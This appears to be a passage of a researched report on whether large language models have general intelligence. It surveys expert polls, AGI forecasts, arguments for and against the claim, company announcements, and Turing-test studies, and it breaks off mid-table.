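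Respondents largely agreed on what intelligence requires. From a list of criteria, 86 per cent chose generalisation, which the questionnaire explained as handling new types of data and situations. Adaptability and reasoning each got 83 per cent. For each of these three criteria, between 54 and 59 per cent thought current LLMs lacked it. More people said LLMs are not intelligent than said they lacked any one of the three, so the sceptics did not all have the same gap in mind. Some may have been thinking of consciousness, which 63 per cent said LLMs lack, although only 35 per cent considered it relevant to intelligence.

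The definition that Agüera y Arcas prefers, under which even bacteria are intelligent, seems to have had little support. Højer and colleagues also gave respondents a list of living things and machines and asked which they considered intelligent. Almost everyone chose human adults. Fewer respondents chose LLM chatbots than ants, but more chose them than amoebas. Slightly fewer chose AI agents built on LLMs than plain chatbots, which is odd if intelligence depends on acting on one's surroundings.

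When Højer and colleagues asked which existing tests measure intelligence, 62 per cent of respondents said that no adequate test exists. The most popular tests, chosen by 37 per cent, were tests of generalisation, which give a system problems unlike those it trained on. Fewer chose IQ tests, professional exams or the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The first result matters most for Agüera y Arcas's argument, because a researcher who thinks no adequate test exists can accept that LLMs pass nearly every test people pass and still be unpersuaded by it. To persuade such a researcher, Agüera y Arcas would first have to show that the tests measure what he says they do.

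### Who said yes

Responses differed widely by career stage. About 77 per cent of senior researchers disagreed that current LLMs are intelligent, but about 48 per cent of postdoctoral researchers and 56 per cent of students agreed. A sample with more students could have produced a much closer overall result. The survey does not explain the difference, but younger researchers may use the models more, and older ones may remember earlier waves of excitement about AI that came to nothing.

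Opinion varied at least as much by discipline as by career stage. Unexpectedly, those who gave AI as their main field were among the most sceptical. About 73 per cent of them disagreed, as did about 86 per cent of respondents in computational linguistics, the field closest to language models. Cognitive scientists were more evenly divided, with around 45 per cent agreeing. The only field with a majority in favour was human-computer interaction, which had eight respondents.

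The 16 per cent of respondents who said they were trying to create intelligent technology were more likely to think that it already existed. Those who study technology's effects on society were more likely to disagree strongly that it did. Agüera y Arcas suspects that pride makes experts resist the claim. This correlation is equally consistent with the opposite bias, in which people who build such systems are inclined to think they have succeeded. Or researchers who already believe LLMs are intelligent may choose to work on them.

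The survey has several weaknesses. Højer and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, mostly in Europe and North America. Of the respondents, 240 worked or studied in academia and 59 in industry. Some respondents objected to the lack of an "unsure" option, and one wrote that there is "no threshold" between intelligent and unintelligent systems. Another 86 people started the questionnaire but didn't finish it, and many of them left when the questions about intelligence began, so people who find the concept of intelligence confused are probably underrepresented.

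### An earlier question about understanding

The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 gives some idea of how opinion had been moving. The survey, which received 327 valid responses, asked whether a generative model trained only on text could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Højer and colleagues report that respondents split evenly. The question was about what such a model could achieve, so respondents could say yes without believing that the models of 2022 understood anything.

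Højer and colleagues found that only 36 per cent of their respondents named understanding as something that current LLMs lack. They take this as a sign that opinion had changed since 2022, and it may have. But the comparison is weak, because respondents who left the box unticked did not necessarily think that LLMs understand language. About 47 per cent of the same respondents also did not mark ChatGPT as lacking embodiment, although it has no body.

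If one does take the boxes at face value, about 64 per cent of respondents did not mark understanding as missing, yet 71 per cent denied that LLMs are intelligent, so at least 35 per cent (64 + 71 − 100) must have done both. Many researchers were apparently willing to accept that LLMs have understanding, or at least not to deny it, while still refusing to call them intelligent. Evidence that researchers have become more impressed with what LLMs can do with language is therefore not evidence that they think LLMs are intelligent.

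### What forecasts imply

Far more surveys have asked when AI will reach some milestone. AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term consequences of AI, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers answered. Their combined forecast, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, gave a 10 per cent chance that machines could perform every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In the 2022 round, the 50 per cent date was 13 years later.

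AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published the results in September 2026. The median date was 2042. If the definition and the mix of respondents stayed much the same, the date researchers expected moved five years earlier in about fourteen months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defined AGI differently, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A panel of experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050. But this date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of its members would agree it had arrived by then. Combining the two figures gives a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the chance reaches 50 per cent somewhat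 later.

These dates show only that most respondents think machines do not yet meet the particular definition in their survey. Under AI Impacts' definition, a machine that could do all human work but cost twice as much as the workers would not count. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's, a machine as capable as the average accountant, lawyer and engineer would not count either, although no human being is all three. Agüera y Arcas could forecast 2042 or 2050 for either milestone without contradicting anything he wrote in *Nature*.

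The dates are also hard to reconcile. The AI Impacts date is the earlier of the two, even though it is for doing every task, including physical work, which should take longer to automate than office work alone. Progress between the surveys can't explain this, because the more recent survey has the later date. The respondents were different people, and the Forecasting Research Institute set a high standard of performance and asked about agreement among experts, which might lag behind the technology. The two medians are eight years apart, which is too little to mean much.

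O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to forecasting surveys altogether, arguing that they treat researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact year forecast. It is a weaker reason to doubt that most researchers think these milestones are still ahead, because to judge that, they only have to compare a definition with the systems they can already use.

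### Response rates and missing employers

Even a careful survey of AI researchers can have a low response rate. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, for what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers. About 7,600 began the survey, and the final analysis covers 4,260, or roughly 4 per cent of those invited. Another large survey of AI scientists had a response rate of 8 per cent. Nobody can calculate a response rate for surveys advertised openly on social media and mailing lists, such as the one by Højer and colleagues, because the number of people who saw the invitation is unknown.

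A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate, but it may mislead if the people who didn't respond hold different views from those who did. Staff at the companies that build the largest models are the most obviously underrepresented group. They see unreleased systems and know more than outsiders about how performance changes with scale, and they have a financial interest in the answer. Only 19 per cent of AAAI's respondents gave a corporate affiliation, and many of those may work for companies that don't train large models.

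As a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose that corporate respondents to AAAI's question had split evenly on whether scaling would work. About 82 per cent of everyone else would then have had to be doubtful for the overall figure to reach 76 per cent. If half the sample had come from companies, with opinion within each group unchanged, the overall figure would have been about 66 per cent. A majority would still have been doubtful despite a fairly large difference of opinion between industry and everyone else, but not if nearly everyone in industry had disagreed with nearly everyone outside it.

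The age of the answers is a bigger problem. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers in June and July 2024 but did not publish the results until March 2026. The AI Impacts survey took even longer to appear, at about 21 months. Højer and colleagues finished collecting answers in January 2025, and AAAI published its results two months later. GPT-5 came out that August and did far better than GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist. Respondents to both main surveys were therefore judging weaker systems than those available to Agüera y Arcas when he wrote in November.

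It is hard to guess whether newer models would have changed many minds. Researchers who objected that models were poor at mathematics had good reason to reconsider during 2025, but those who thought an intelligent system must keep learning from experience did not, since GPT-5 still could not do so. Højer and colleagues found that 29 per cent of respondents considered current systems intelligent and 40 per cent expected future systems based on similar technology to be, so on balance only about one in ten thought that further progress of the same kind would make the difference.

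### Public opinion

Good data on whether the public thinks LLMs have general intelligence are scarce. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which reports on a survey of public attitudes to AI, gives median predictions of two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Most researchers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing, and superintelligence should be harder to build than either, so these medians suggest that respondents were reacting to the words more than to any definition. That weakens the literal reading, which is that the typical respondent thought AGI was close but not yet here.

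More careful comparisons between researchers and the public have covered other questions. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87 per cent of researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in a 2023 survey. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers, but 36 per cent of the public, thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives. These figures can't test Agüera y Arcas's impression that ordinary people accept the claim more readily than experts do, because people can be less hopeful about a technology than experts are and still think it more intelligent.

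When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI, about 5 per cent mentioned the public's poor understanding of it and another 5 per cent mentioned hype. One respondent complained that people fail to see that current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods".

### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence suggests that most researchers in 2025 did not think LLMs were intelligent, let alone generally intelligent. About seven in ten said so when Højer and colleagues surveyed them at the start of the year, and the doubts about scaling that AAAI recorded fit with this. Agüera y Arcas was therefore right that most of his colleagues disagreed with him. But more than a quarter of the respondents, including a majority of the students, would have agreed with him at least that LLMs are intelligent.

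There is no comparable measurement for 2026, as neither survey appears to have been repeated since GPT-5 came out. The five-year shift in AI Impacts' forecasts became public in September 2026, but it happened before the end of 2024 and concerns when machines will do all human work. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in 2026, and its median date of 2050 suggests that most experts still thought a demanding form of AGI was decades away. Its forecast doesn't show whether they had become more willing to say that the models they were using had a more ordinary kind of general intelligence.

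## How have researchers argued for and against the claim?

Surveys count the researchers who doubt that LLMs are intelligent but don't assess their reasons. Researchers have argued the question in print since at least 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote an essay on it, and they were still doing so in November 2026. They disagree about what general intelligence requires and what the models can do. The hardest disagreement to settle is whether good performance could ever prove intelligence.

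### The 2023 essay

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT, Claude and similar models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC already had the property that mattered, which was that engineers could program it for many purposes.

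They listed five ways in which the models are general. The models cover any topic that people have written about online, and they do many kinds of task, from summarising to customer support. Some work with images and sound as well as text. They converse in dozens of languages and can translate between two languages even if the training data contained no translations from one to the other. Finally, users can teach them new tasks in a prompt, either with a few examples or with a description alone. For instance, a user might define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some. ("Give" and "take" would do.)

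The last item is the most important, because the other four could describe a large bundle of narrow skills. A program that translates a hundred languages is broad, but it still does only what its engineers built it to do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig draw the line between narrow and general intelligence at the ability to take on tasks a model's designers never imagined. Beyond that line, they think general intelligence varies only by degree, which they would record on a scorecard with many dimensions.

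They claimed that the models were competent at almost any information task people can do, as long as someone can pose and answer it in ordinary language and measure the result. Those conditions exclude much of what people use their intelligence for, such as noticing that a friend is upset or running a busy kitchen. Calling the models competent was also generous in 2023. They acknowledged that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. They replied, correctly, that fixing every flaw would require a superintelligence, but an accountant who kept getting simple sums wrong would not be competent.

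They gave four explanations for why most commentators resisted their conclusion:

- doubts about the tests
- commitment to rival theories of AI, especially symbolic AI
- a belief that people, or living things, are special
- worry about what AGI would do to the economy

Only the first of the four reasons counts against the conclusion itself, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig largely accept it. They acknowledge that developers often tune a model to the exact kinds of question on an exam. The other three mostly concern critics' motives, though a researcher may believe in symbolic AI because of the evidence for it.

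The essay's most useful idea is to distinguish two kinds of criticism. An empirical critic predicts that a system built in a certain way will fail at something, and is wrong if it succeeds. A prescriptive critic says that the system must also be built in the right way, however well it performs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticism, arguing that passing a good test should be enough, and that if a test isn't good enough, people should improve it. This assumes that some test could be good enough, which several later critics deny. They also point out that a neural network can in theory approximate any function a computer can calculate, but that only shows that a suitable network exists, not that training on text will find it.

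### The case in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues made the fullest case for the claim in their February 2026 *Nature* comment. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on data science and philosophy. They discussed the question for about a year, according to Erika Johnson, who reported on the comment for their university, UC San Diego.

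They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They then refine it to mean having enough breadth and depth of mental ability, in a passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Breadth means abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them. They set no exact threshold for "enough" and rely on clear cases instead. People have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, but many possible systems fall between the two.

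Chen and colleagues also say that a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every subject, working the way a brain does or outperforming people. They think critics often unfairly demand more of machines than of any individual person. In Johnson's report, Chen sums up by saying that if individual people have general intelligence, current LLMs do too.

They sort the evidence into three levels. The first, named after the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert level, requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman level, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say the leading LLMs have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker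 evidence.

This ranking works better for people than for machines. Someone who wins a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad can almost certainly remember next week what a colleague told them today, so nobody needs to test that. GPT-5 solved hard mathematical problems but scored zero for storing new memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist. A machine that succeeds at expert tasks therefore doesn't necessarily have the ordinary abilities that experts usually have, and a fair test of a machine may have to include tasks too basic to be worth testing in people.

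Chen and colleagues think that the reasoning we use to judge each other's intelligence now applies to LLMs. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we infer that they understand from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. If a student solves one seemingly unfamiliar problem, she might have been lucky or have seen the answer before. If she solves fifty problems in six subjects, intelligence is a much better explanation than luck or having seen the answers.

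*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, objects to the question more than to the argument. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. It also criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of the robots in *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*. Chen and colleagues accept that there is no sharp boundary, so they could agree with much of this. But the objection makes their subtitle, "The evidence is clear", hard to defend, because evidence can't be clear about a question that has several meanings.

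### Bodies and goals

Some objections depend almost entirely on how one defines intelligence. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quoted several of Chen and colleagues' answers to such objections in its post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and philosophers responded below the post.

One objection is that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. They attribute the objection to bias in favour of humans. Daniel Story responds that Chen and colleagues' starting definition refers to what humans can do, which includes controlling a body. This inconsistency is real, but Chen and colleagues could repair it by relying on the word "almost" in "almost all cognitive tasks".

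Will Conner made a better version of the objection, pointing out that Hawking had a body. He suggested that a body matters because it lets a creature get feedback from its surroundings and adapt. But software can get feedback without a body. An LLM that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is adapting to its surroundings, though they are much simpler than a street or a kitchen. If feedback is what matters, the objection depends on how many kinds of surroundings a model can adapt to, which people can test.

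Another objection is that LLMs have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues agree that the models of early 2026 did not set their own goals, and that even coding agents typically started work only when a user asked. They answer that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when consulted. Conner thinks this answer is far too hasty. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly.

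The Oracle comparison is a better argument that the models are intelligent than that their intelligence is general. We would not call a person stupid if they answered every question well but never started anything. But we might hesitate to say that they could do almost everything other people can, since running a household or a research project involves deciding what to do next. The two sides could agree about how the models behave and still disagree about whether their intelligence is general. Conner defines "general" more strictly, and no experiment could show that he is wrong to do so.

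### What the models can do

Other objections are at least partly factual, so new models can make them out of date. The best known is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Commenters argued about this at length under *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports. Several distinguished interpolation, which fills gaps between known examples, from extrapolation, which goes beyond them. One said that an LLM could write a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern because it had seen both, but that nobody should expect it to come up with "Eleanor Rigby". Another, who works on computer vision, agreed that LLMs probably only interpolate, but thought that most human work, including most science, is interpolation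 too.

A third commenter, who has written reviews of this research with the philosopher Raphaël Millière, doubted that the distinction still helps. If examples differ in only one respect, such as length, a new one will usually fall between two old ones. But texts differ in so many respects that almost any new one combines them in a way that falls outside the range of the old ones, so by that standard LLMs extrapolate all the time. He thought it was more useful to look for the methods a model has learned internally, and mentioned studies that have found some.

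Mathematics offers a practical test, because a proof of an open problem can't have come straight from the training data unless somebody had already proved it. In early cases, LLMs solved some of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. The critics Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite Terence Tao's view that these results mainly reflected fast searching and recombining of known techniques, and add that some of the problems were open because few people had tried them. A paper quoted on Leiter Reports likewise says that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems it covers, and that several earlier AI solutions turned out to be in the literature already.

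That was a reasonable assessment in February 2026, but it may have been out of date by the end of the year. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's model. Inc. Russia reports that the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and carries a million-dollar prize. The first version of the proof had more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and the proof passed the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet recognised the problem as solved.

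If the proof is correct, critics can't discount it by saying the problem was open because it was obscure. They would also find it hard to dismiss the work as recombining known ideas without saying the same of much human mathematics. But Alpöge is an expert who worked with the model, and his announcement doesn't make clear how much of the proof came from each. The proof is also evidence about mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and not about the many kinds of task where it can't.

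Critics also say that LLMs lack a "world model", an internal representation of how things outside the text behave. Chen and colleagues answer that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen under different circumstances. This definition replaces a question about a model's insides with one that people can test. Ali Hasan objected on Daily Nous that the answer ignores John Searle's argument that a system could manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them. Some of the evidence was also unfavourable. A commenter on Leiter Reports described how the statistician Gary Smith asked LLMs to draw a possum with five body parts labelled. They drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, putting "ear" on a foot, for example. The computer-vision researcher blamed the way developers had attached image software to the language model, and expected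 them to fix it within one to three years.

A related complaint is that LLMs know only words. Chen and colleagues reply that language is the best tool people have for recording knowledge about the world. Leiter, who is also a law professor, gave a good example of what language leaves out. He said researchers had found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than judges. He thinks this is because LLMs learn from published decisions, while judges also have reasons they don't write down. The example suggests that more text of the same kind would not make LLMs decide cases as judges do. It doesn't show that LLMs lack general intelligence, since law students have it too.

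Chen and colleagues say that hallucination, where models state falsehoods as fact, is becoming less of a problem, and that people also confidently state false memories. Elisa Freschi replied that models make mistakes people never would, and that the word "hallucination" hides this difference. Another reader of Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where their knowledge ends, and suspected that LLMs can't.

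Some evidence supports this last suspicion. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compared how people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their verdicts often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give a firm answer, even if the input stated that the evidence was uncertain. The study dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. Its finding is a good reason not to rely on an LLM's confidence, but a weaker reason to deny that LLMs have general intelligence, since many intelligent people are overconfident.

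Chen and colleagues give their weakest answer to the objection that LLMs need far more data than children do. They reply that someone who took ten years to master chess plays just as well as someone who took one. That is true of their skill at chess, but Chollet rejects that kind of measure, and the faster learner will probably do better at a new game.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar point on 22 November 2026, after Elon Musk said the Riemann announcement marked the arrival of superintelligence. In a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of driving data and still no car that can drive itself everywhere. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do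 without training.

One reader answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, but that is only about 100,000 waking hours, and a billion hours of data is 10,000 times as much. Another reader noted that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, which fairly corrects the impression that the technology has failed. LeCun was also attacking a claim about superintelligence. His examples concern cars and robots, so they count against LLMs only if general intelligence includes handling the physical world, and nobody doubts the general intelligence of the many people who never learn to drive.

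A commenter on Leiter Reports suggested making the comparison fair by giving the person and the machine the same energy and space. That would measure efficiency, but a person who needed twice as much food as everyone else would not be half as intelligent. Data needs matter more than energy needs because a system that needs a thousand examples will fail when it has only three, and situations with few examples are common in ordinary life. LLMs can learn some things from a few examples in a prompt, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig stressed, so the practical question is how far that ability extends.

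### What behaviour can prove

*Nature* published two letters in reply to Chen and colleagues, and both challenge the inference from behaviour to intelligence. In *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing good performance on particular tasks with intelligence as a whole, and of lowering the standard for AGI to suit current models.

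*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their case, argues that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Its example is a 1964 experiment in which researchers taught pigeons to pick out photographs that had people in them. The pigeons could do this with photographs they had never seen, but that did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. The example is effective against anyone who relies on one test, but less so against Chen and colleagues, who rely on many. Success at tasks as different as writing essays and solving equations would be better evidence of flexible reasoning than success at sorting photographs.

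But the number of tests matters less if they all have the same weakness. Developers have strong financial reasons to train models on well-known tests or similar material, so even a hundred good results may not be independent evidence. Salvaggio also objects that engineers design LLMs to produce text that readers will take for the work of a mind, so treating that text as evidence of a mind is circular. This is a good objection to the Turing test and any other test that depends on how a reply strikes the reader, but it is much weaker against results that don't depend on anyone's impression. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and a proof that a computer can check likewise either passes or fails.

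Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat two different arguments as one. The first is that behaviour alone can't show that a system has general intelligence. The second is that the behaviour of LLMs falls short, because they lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks, are sensitive to how a question is worded and depend on people to set up and correct their work. Better models could overcome these weaknesses, but that wouldn't answer the first argument.

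They also appeal to history, saying that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition. That definition supports their demand for breadth, but it doesn't support their view that the underlying process matters, because its formula counts only the rewards an agent collects. The formula also has no pass mark, so it can't show that LLMs have failed to meet the original standard.

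Their economic evidence is also weak. They cite a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms have seen meaningful returns. Slow adoption could explain both, as it could the employment figures. Relying on economic evidence also fits poorly with their complaint, in the same article, that other people have redefined AGI in economic terms.

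The second letter is by Alfredo Vannacci, a medical doctor at the University of Florence and co-author of *Can humans learn empathy from a machine?*. He lists the philosophy of AI among his interests on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we can't treat people and LLMs as two black boxes and judge them in the same way. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour, he argues, so intelligence is the best explanation we have. Engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. He thinks this already explains what LLMs do, so we don't need to add intelligence to the explanation.

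*Intelligenza umana e LLM*, an Italian article about the letter, argues that a system can be complex without being mysterious. An engineer may be unable to trace the steps that led to a particular answer and still know what kind of system produced it. The article does not claim that AGI is impossible, but it argues that establishing that a system has AGI would require showing behaviour that the system's known mechanism cannot fully explain.

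No machine could meet that condition. A computer's behaviour always follows from its mechanism, however intelligent it is, and the same is presumably true of brains. If neuroscientists explained every human thought by cells and chemistry, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. The same behaviour can be correctly explained both by mechanism and by intelligence. For example, a chess program's winning move follows from its code and is also a good way to attack the king.

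Vannacci also overstates how much the known principle explains. "It predicts tokens" describes the task that developers trained the network to do, not the method it learned for doing it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point by comparison with evolution, which produced human thought even though its objectives are as simple as staying alive and reproducing. Bergen, one of the people Vannacci is answering, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

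On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more modest version of Vannacci's argument, which is harder to answer. He wrote that an inference to the best explanation should take account of everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A glance is usually enough to identify a piece of fruit in a shop, but if you knew that many people had been making convincing imitations, you would want to look more closely. We know that a person who answers well has a human brain and grew up among other people, while an LLM was built by engineers who trained it on a great many human answers. It therefore isn't biased to ask for more evidence from an LLM than from a person.

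Maudlin thinks outputs alone could never be enough to establish intelligence, since a gigantic table of stored answers could in principle produce them. His fruit example supports a weaker conclusion. Someone who suspects that a fruit is an imitation can cut it open, taste it and plant the seeds, and at some point the suspicion becomes unreasonable. The equivalent tests for LLMs are unfamiliar problems, long unsupervised tasks and studies of what happens inside the network. Chen and colleagues are right that evidence accumulates, but the way developers train LLMs is a reason to give less weight to any test they could have prepared for.

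### Other researchers

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell distinguishes between seeming to understand language and understanding it as people do. She also quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who in 2023 compared ChatGPT to a space alien that could suddenly talk to us "in an eerily human way". His comparison leaves open the possibility, which both sides sometimes neglect, that LLMs are intelligent in a way that isn't human.

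Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is a more surprising sceptic, because his essay "The Bitter Lesson" became a standard argument for relying on more computation. But he praised Marcus for having argued "again and again, for the limitations of LLMs", in a message that Marcus quoted in an October 2025 lecture and that *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) reproduces. This puts Sutton on Marcus's side about whether LLMs are the right approach, but it doesn't show whether he would deny that they have any general intelligence now.

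Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent in late November 2026, according to Inc. Russia. This forecast makes sense only if he thinks AGI has not arrived. Yet he also helped propose the levels under which ChatGPT already counted as "Emerging AGI". The two positions are consistent if his forecast refers to a higher level, but we learn little from a researcher's yes or no to "AGI" unless we know which kind they mean.

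### What companies have said

Company executives have a financial interest in saying that AGI is close, and they seldom define it. In early 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term once appeared only in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

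Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further in spring 2026 and told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. His standard was rather low. Buntz explains that Huang meant an AI agent that could create an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app was popular only briefly. Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Few people could build Nvidia either, but an app's success depends heavily on luck and fashion, so one hit would be weak evidence of a wide range of abilities.

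Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at about the same time that he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years, and thought it would be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Five months later, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and Brockman welcomed his audience to "the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that OpenAI did not formally declare it had built AGI. Brockman spoke for himself when he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huang then announced that AGI had arrived, this time without referring to the billion-dollar app. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

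The best evidence for Astra came from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's ARC puzzles. Astra did very well on the newest set, which asks a system to work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. But ARC Prize said in its September report that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Marcus disputed the label within days, according to the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*, and so did specialists quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Bauschard, who writes about education, called Astra "proto-AGI". He saw a major advance in computer use and rapid learning, but no proof that Astra could cope with the full range of real life or do most economically valuable work better than people.

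Brockman's April definition can at least be checked, and Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, has checked a very similar one. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he asks whether Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model newer than Astra, is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only part of them. At his request, the model turned a small keyboard into a games console on the first attempt, without public instructions. He also told it to start a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to build a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming projects.

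Mollick answered "almost". He wrote that the model still fell well behind people in important areas of many tasks, though simple errors and hallucinations no longer explained the gaps.

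## Are there still tests that people pass and machines fail?

Agüera y Arcas claimed in November 2025 that few such tests remain. That claim can be checked, and the answer may have changed since then. A test is relevant only if ordinary people do well on it, which excludes some of the best-known AI benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam consists of specialist academic questions, and FrontierMath consists of mathematical problems that can take a researcher days. Almost nobody could pass either, so a model's score on them doesn't show whether it can do the things most people find easy.

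Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, calls such questions "Ph.D.-plus-plus" problems. In *AI's Achilles Heel*, a 2025 interview in Scientific American, he said that one way to define AGI is by the moment when nobody can come up with problems that people can solve and AI can't, and that we do not have AGI as long as anyone still can. He and Agüera y Arcas were therefore both looking for such problems in 2025, but disagreed about how many were left.

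It makes more sense to count the kinds of weakness that models have than the benchmarks they fail, because anyone who finds one weakness can write hundreds of questions about it. To say that "people" pass a test is ambiguous, because some benchmarks report what a group of people can solve between them, which is much more than its average member can.

### Passing for a person

The oldest such test is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a game in which an interrogator has to spot the machine. People often quote a pass mark based on five minutes of conversation and a 70 per cent rate of correct guesses. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on newer versions of the game, points out that those figures come from Turing's prediction about the machines of around 2000. His actual criterion was whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as they were when a man was pretending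 to be a woman.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a three-party version of the test. An interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human. If interrogators can't tell the two apart, they should choose the system half the time. The interrogators and human partners were 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

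The models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told them only that they were taking part in a Turing test, while the persona prompt told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Two weaker systems, including ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, served as a check on the interrogators. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 new people and 15-minute conversations.

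| System | Judged human, 5 minutes | Judged human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
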